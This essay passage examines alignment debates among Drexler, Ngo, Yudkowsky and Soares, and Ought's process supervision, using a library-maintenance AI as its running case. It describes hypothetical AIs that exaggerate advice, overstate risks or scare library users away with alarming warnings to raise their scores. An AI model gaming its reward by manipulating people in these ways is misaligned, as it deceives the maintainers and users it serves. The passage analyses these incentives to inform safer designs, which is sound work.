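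Drexler distinguished between optimizing advice for what happens after the AI gives it and optimizing it for what would happen if the client followed it. Suppose an AI advises a maintainer on two designs. Design A would be worth 10 and design B 7, but she distrusts A. Given honest descriptions of both, she has a 50% chance of adopting A if the AI recommends A, and a 90% chance of adopting B if it recommends B. An AI scored on the actual result expects 5 from recommending A and 6.3 from recommending B, so it will recommend the worse design unless it can talk her into A by exaggerating. An AI scored on the recommended design's value if adopted will recommend A and gain nothing from exaggerating. Drexler warned that competition might still favor AIs that tell clients what they like to hear.

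Ngo later defended the possibility of less agentic AI against Yudkowsky, but he was skeptical of Drexler. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly, including writing those comments. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he didn't see how separate services could share that work. A service that combined the others for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and time to follow long plans, so it would be hard to keep within narrow limits.

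Hyrum's law adds to the difficulty, because the services would have interfaces too. A service that reviews code might come to rely on the way another service orders its explanations, and then miss errors after an upgrade changes that order. The combination could fail even if each service stayed within its contract. A person or another service would have to understand how they work together.

### Judging the work instead of the result

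The research organization Ought proposed another way to limit what an AI aims at. Its *The spectrum* (2022) compares rewarding a system for how well things turn out (supervising outcomes) with judging whether each step is the right thing to do (supervising process). Engineers trusted the plan for the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and how they fitted together, and they couldn't first watch a hundred similar telescopes succeed or fail. Programmers also reason about what each line and function does.

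An AI trained this way has less reason to manipulate the measure of success, because its reward doesn't depend on a final score. But careful reasoning about each line wouldn't necessarily have protected Ann, since every step of heapsort is correct. The process would have needed a step like "compare the new order with the old one", and people would add that step only if they already knew that order mattered. So supervising the process can keep an AI's aims narrow, but the supervisors have to supply the knowledge of what tends to break.

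Supervising how an AI works, rather than judging it by outcomes, may also be hard to sustain. Ought expected strong pressure to train whole systems on a single overall score, because this almost always improves that score, even as the parts become harder to understand. It placed Drexler's AI services between process-based and outcome-based systems, since each service has a clear role but developers optimize it for outcomes.

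### From wide effects to wide aims

A program can affect distant people without aiming at anything that concerns them, so effects beyond its contract imply nothing about its aims. Cloudflare's engineers made a change to save memory, and it caused office switches to reboot. A program with narrow aims can still do harm, since the optimizer that delayed Ann considered only memory and the contract. An AI that ignores the outside world breaks things by accident, but if it cares how that world turns out, it may start acting to change it.

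Predicting a breakage is different from steering people to avoid it. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans but does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board. It searches only over moves in the game. A coding agent could similarly use a detailed model of its library's users but choose only among edits to the library.

That restriction still lets the AI influence people, because documentation and error messages are also edits and can change what people do. Its predictions can influence people too. An AI rewarded for each week without a breakage gains by overstating the danger of each change, because frightened maintainers release less. It would be better to reward the AI only for accurate predictions about the changes maintainers do release, though it might still gain by discouraging changes whose effects are hard to predict.

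It also matters who weighs the costs. The kernel's developers had to decide whether speed for most programs justified breaking TCMalloc. An AI could have estimated the consequences of each option and left the choice to Torvalds. Drexler (2025) recommends this division of labor, modeled on human organizations, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Some systems propose plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan and check the results. The systems that act have limited authority and resources, however capable they are. Drexler includes limits on time and budget in a separate comparison of single agents with such organizations.

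He doesn't think this prevents every failure. One difficulty is the number of decisions. If agents propose 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to consider, the decisions take 50 hours a day, or full-time work for more than six people. A company would probably let the AI handle the minor ones. The AI would then have to decide which changes were minor, which requires a judgment about users.

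### An update that breaks nobody

Suppose an AI maintains a library that reads address lists from text files. The contract covers only correctly formatted files, but the current version also guesses what faulty lines mean. A new version is simpler and twice as fast, but it rejects faulty lines. Of the 1,000 programs that use the library, 20 rely on the guesses. The AI's instructions are to ship the update without breaking anyone's program.

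The AI could keep the old guessing code and use it whenever the new code meets a faulty line. It would check this with differential testing on a large collection of files. It wouldn't need to know who uses the library, because the old version shows what to preserve. But the maintainers would have two sets of code to look after, and the AI still couldn't guarantee that the update would break nobody's program. Even the higher speed could break a program that relied on the delay, so the only completely safe choice is not to update the library.

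The AI could ask a maintainer whether rejecting faulty lines is acceptable. To do this, it only needs to understand users well enough to see that the question is worth asking. The maintainer might not know about the 20 programs, but she could decide how much risk to take.

The AI could repair the dependent programs by adding a step that corrects faulty lines before the library reads them. This requires a model of what each program needs. If the AI finds 12 of the 20 programs in public code and all their owners accept the repair, the other eight still break. If its score depends on how many owners accept, it has an incentive to become persuasive.

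Finally, it could discourage people from relying on the guesses. An honest note that the library doesn't support faulty files is good practice. But the AI could also print alarming warnings until the 20 programs' owners switched to another library. (The warnings might themselves break a program that reads the library's output.)

| Option | Model of users | Goal about users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old guesses | None | None |
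| Ask a maintainer | Enough to see that the change might matter | None, unless approval earns a reward |
| Repair the dependents | What each program needs | Their programs should work, and they should accept the repairs |
| Discourage use | How people respond to notes and warnings | They should stop relying on the guesses |

Suppose the AI scores higher when fewer programs fail on release day and when the code is simpler. Keeping the guesses and driving the 20 owners away beforehand both result in no failures, but driving the owners away leaves simpler code, so it scores higher. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a hypothetical paperclip maximizer. For such a machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people nearby are both just outputs that lead to more paperclips.

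The designers could instead count how many of today's 1,000 programs still use the library successfully after the release, so that each owner who left would count as a loss. The designers could also let the AI edit only its own code and require a person to approve every warning. Either change would remove much of the AI's reason or opportunity to drive people away, without making it a worse programmer. The AI can therefore do the job without a goal about what people do, but an instruction to break nobody's program doesn't by itself rule out such a goal.

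### Rare harms and ordinary engineers

A bounded coding service doesn't have to foresee every breakage, because it can run tests, release a change gradually and roll it back if something fails. But these precautions work poorly against rare, delayed or permanent harm. A program that depends on the changed code and runs once a year has only about a 4% chance of running during a two-week staged release. Rollback also wouldn't have repaired a database that the TCMalloc failure had corrupted. In such cases someone has to think about the consequences in advance, as the third premise requires.

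That thinking can take the form of a general rule, such as keeping the old behavior of any code that writes to permanent storage. Yudkowsky doubted that rules could replace planning, because a working rulebook would need a vast number of rules to fit a complicated world. The rule "do what the old version did" partly avoids this objection, because it can be short when the old program contains the details. But it gives no guidance for new software, and sometimes the old behavior must change, as when a security fix has to break at least the attacker's program.

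Jaan Tallinn, who commented on the debate, thought that people rightly prefer rule-following agents because such agents are easier to reason about, and accept that they will be less competent. Many database users would probably make the same choice.

Human programmers miss most of the consequences of their work, so the premise that good engineers take a program's wider effects into account is also exaggerated. Hyrum Wright's colleagues at Google were skilled, but they didn't foresee that editing a comment would break a test. Programmers rely instead on tests, conventions and complaints from users, and an AI could do the same.

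An AI that was only as careful as people and made changes 100 times as fast would cause about 100 times as many accidents. To keep the total from rising, it would have to cause 99% fewer accidents per change. Better predictions about users would help. Stricter rules would too, but they would also block some useful changes. Speed is therefore a stronger reason than skill to expect that developers will want AIs that consider the world outside the code.

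Soares thought that if an AI and a group of people keep revising a plan together and the plan works, they still amount to a planner in the sense that worried him. Another commenter on his 2023 post observed that corporations achieve long-term goals without their core components wanting to. Both seem right about a well-run software project. The project as a whole steers toward software that keeps working, although no single programmer or tool plans for all of its users. Programming doesn't require the AI to be the part that chooses among outcomes for people.

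Economic pressure may produce AIs that plan over the world outside the code, even if programming well doesn't require it. In his reply to Drexler, Ngo described a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, so the company has no reason to keep her. He expected the AIs to merge into one system, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. A maintainer whose AI consistently predicts breakages better than she does is in much the same position as that executive.
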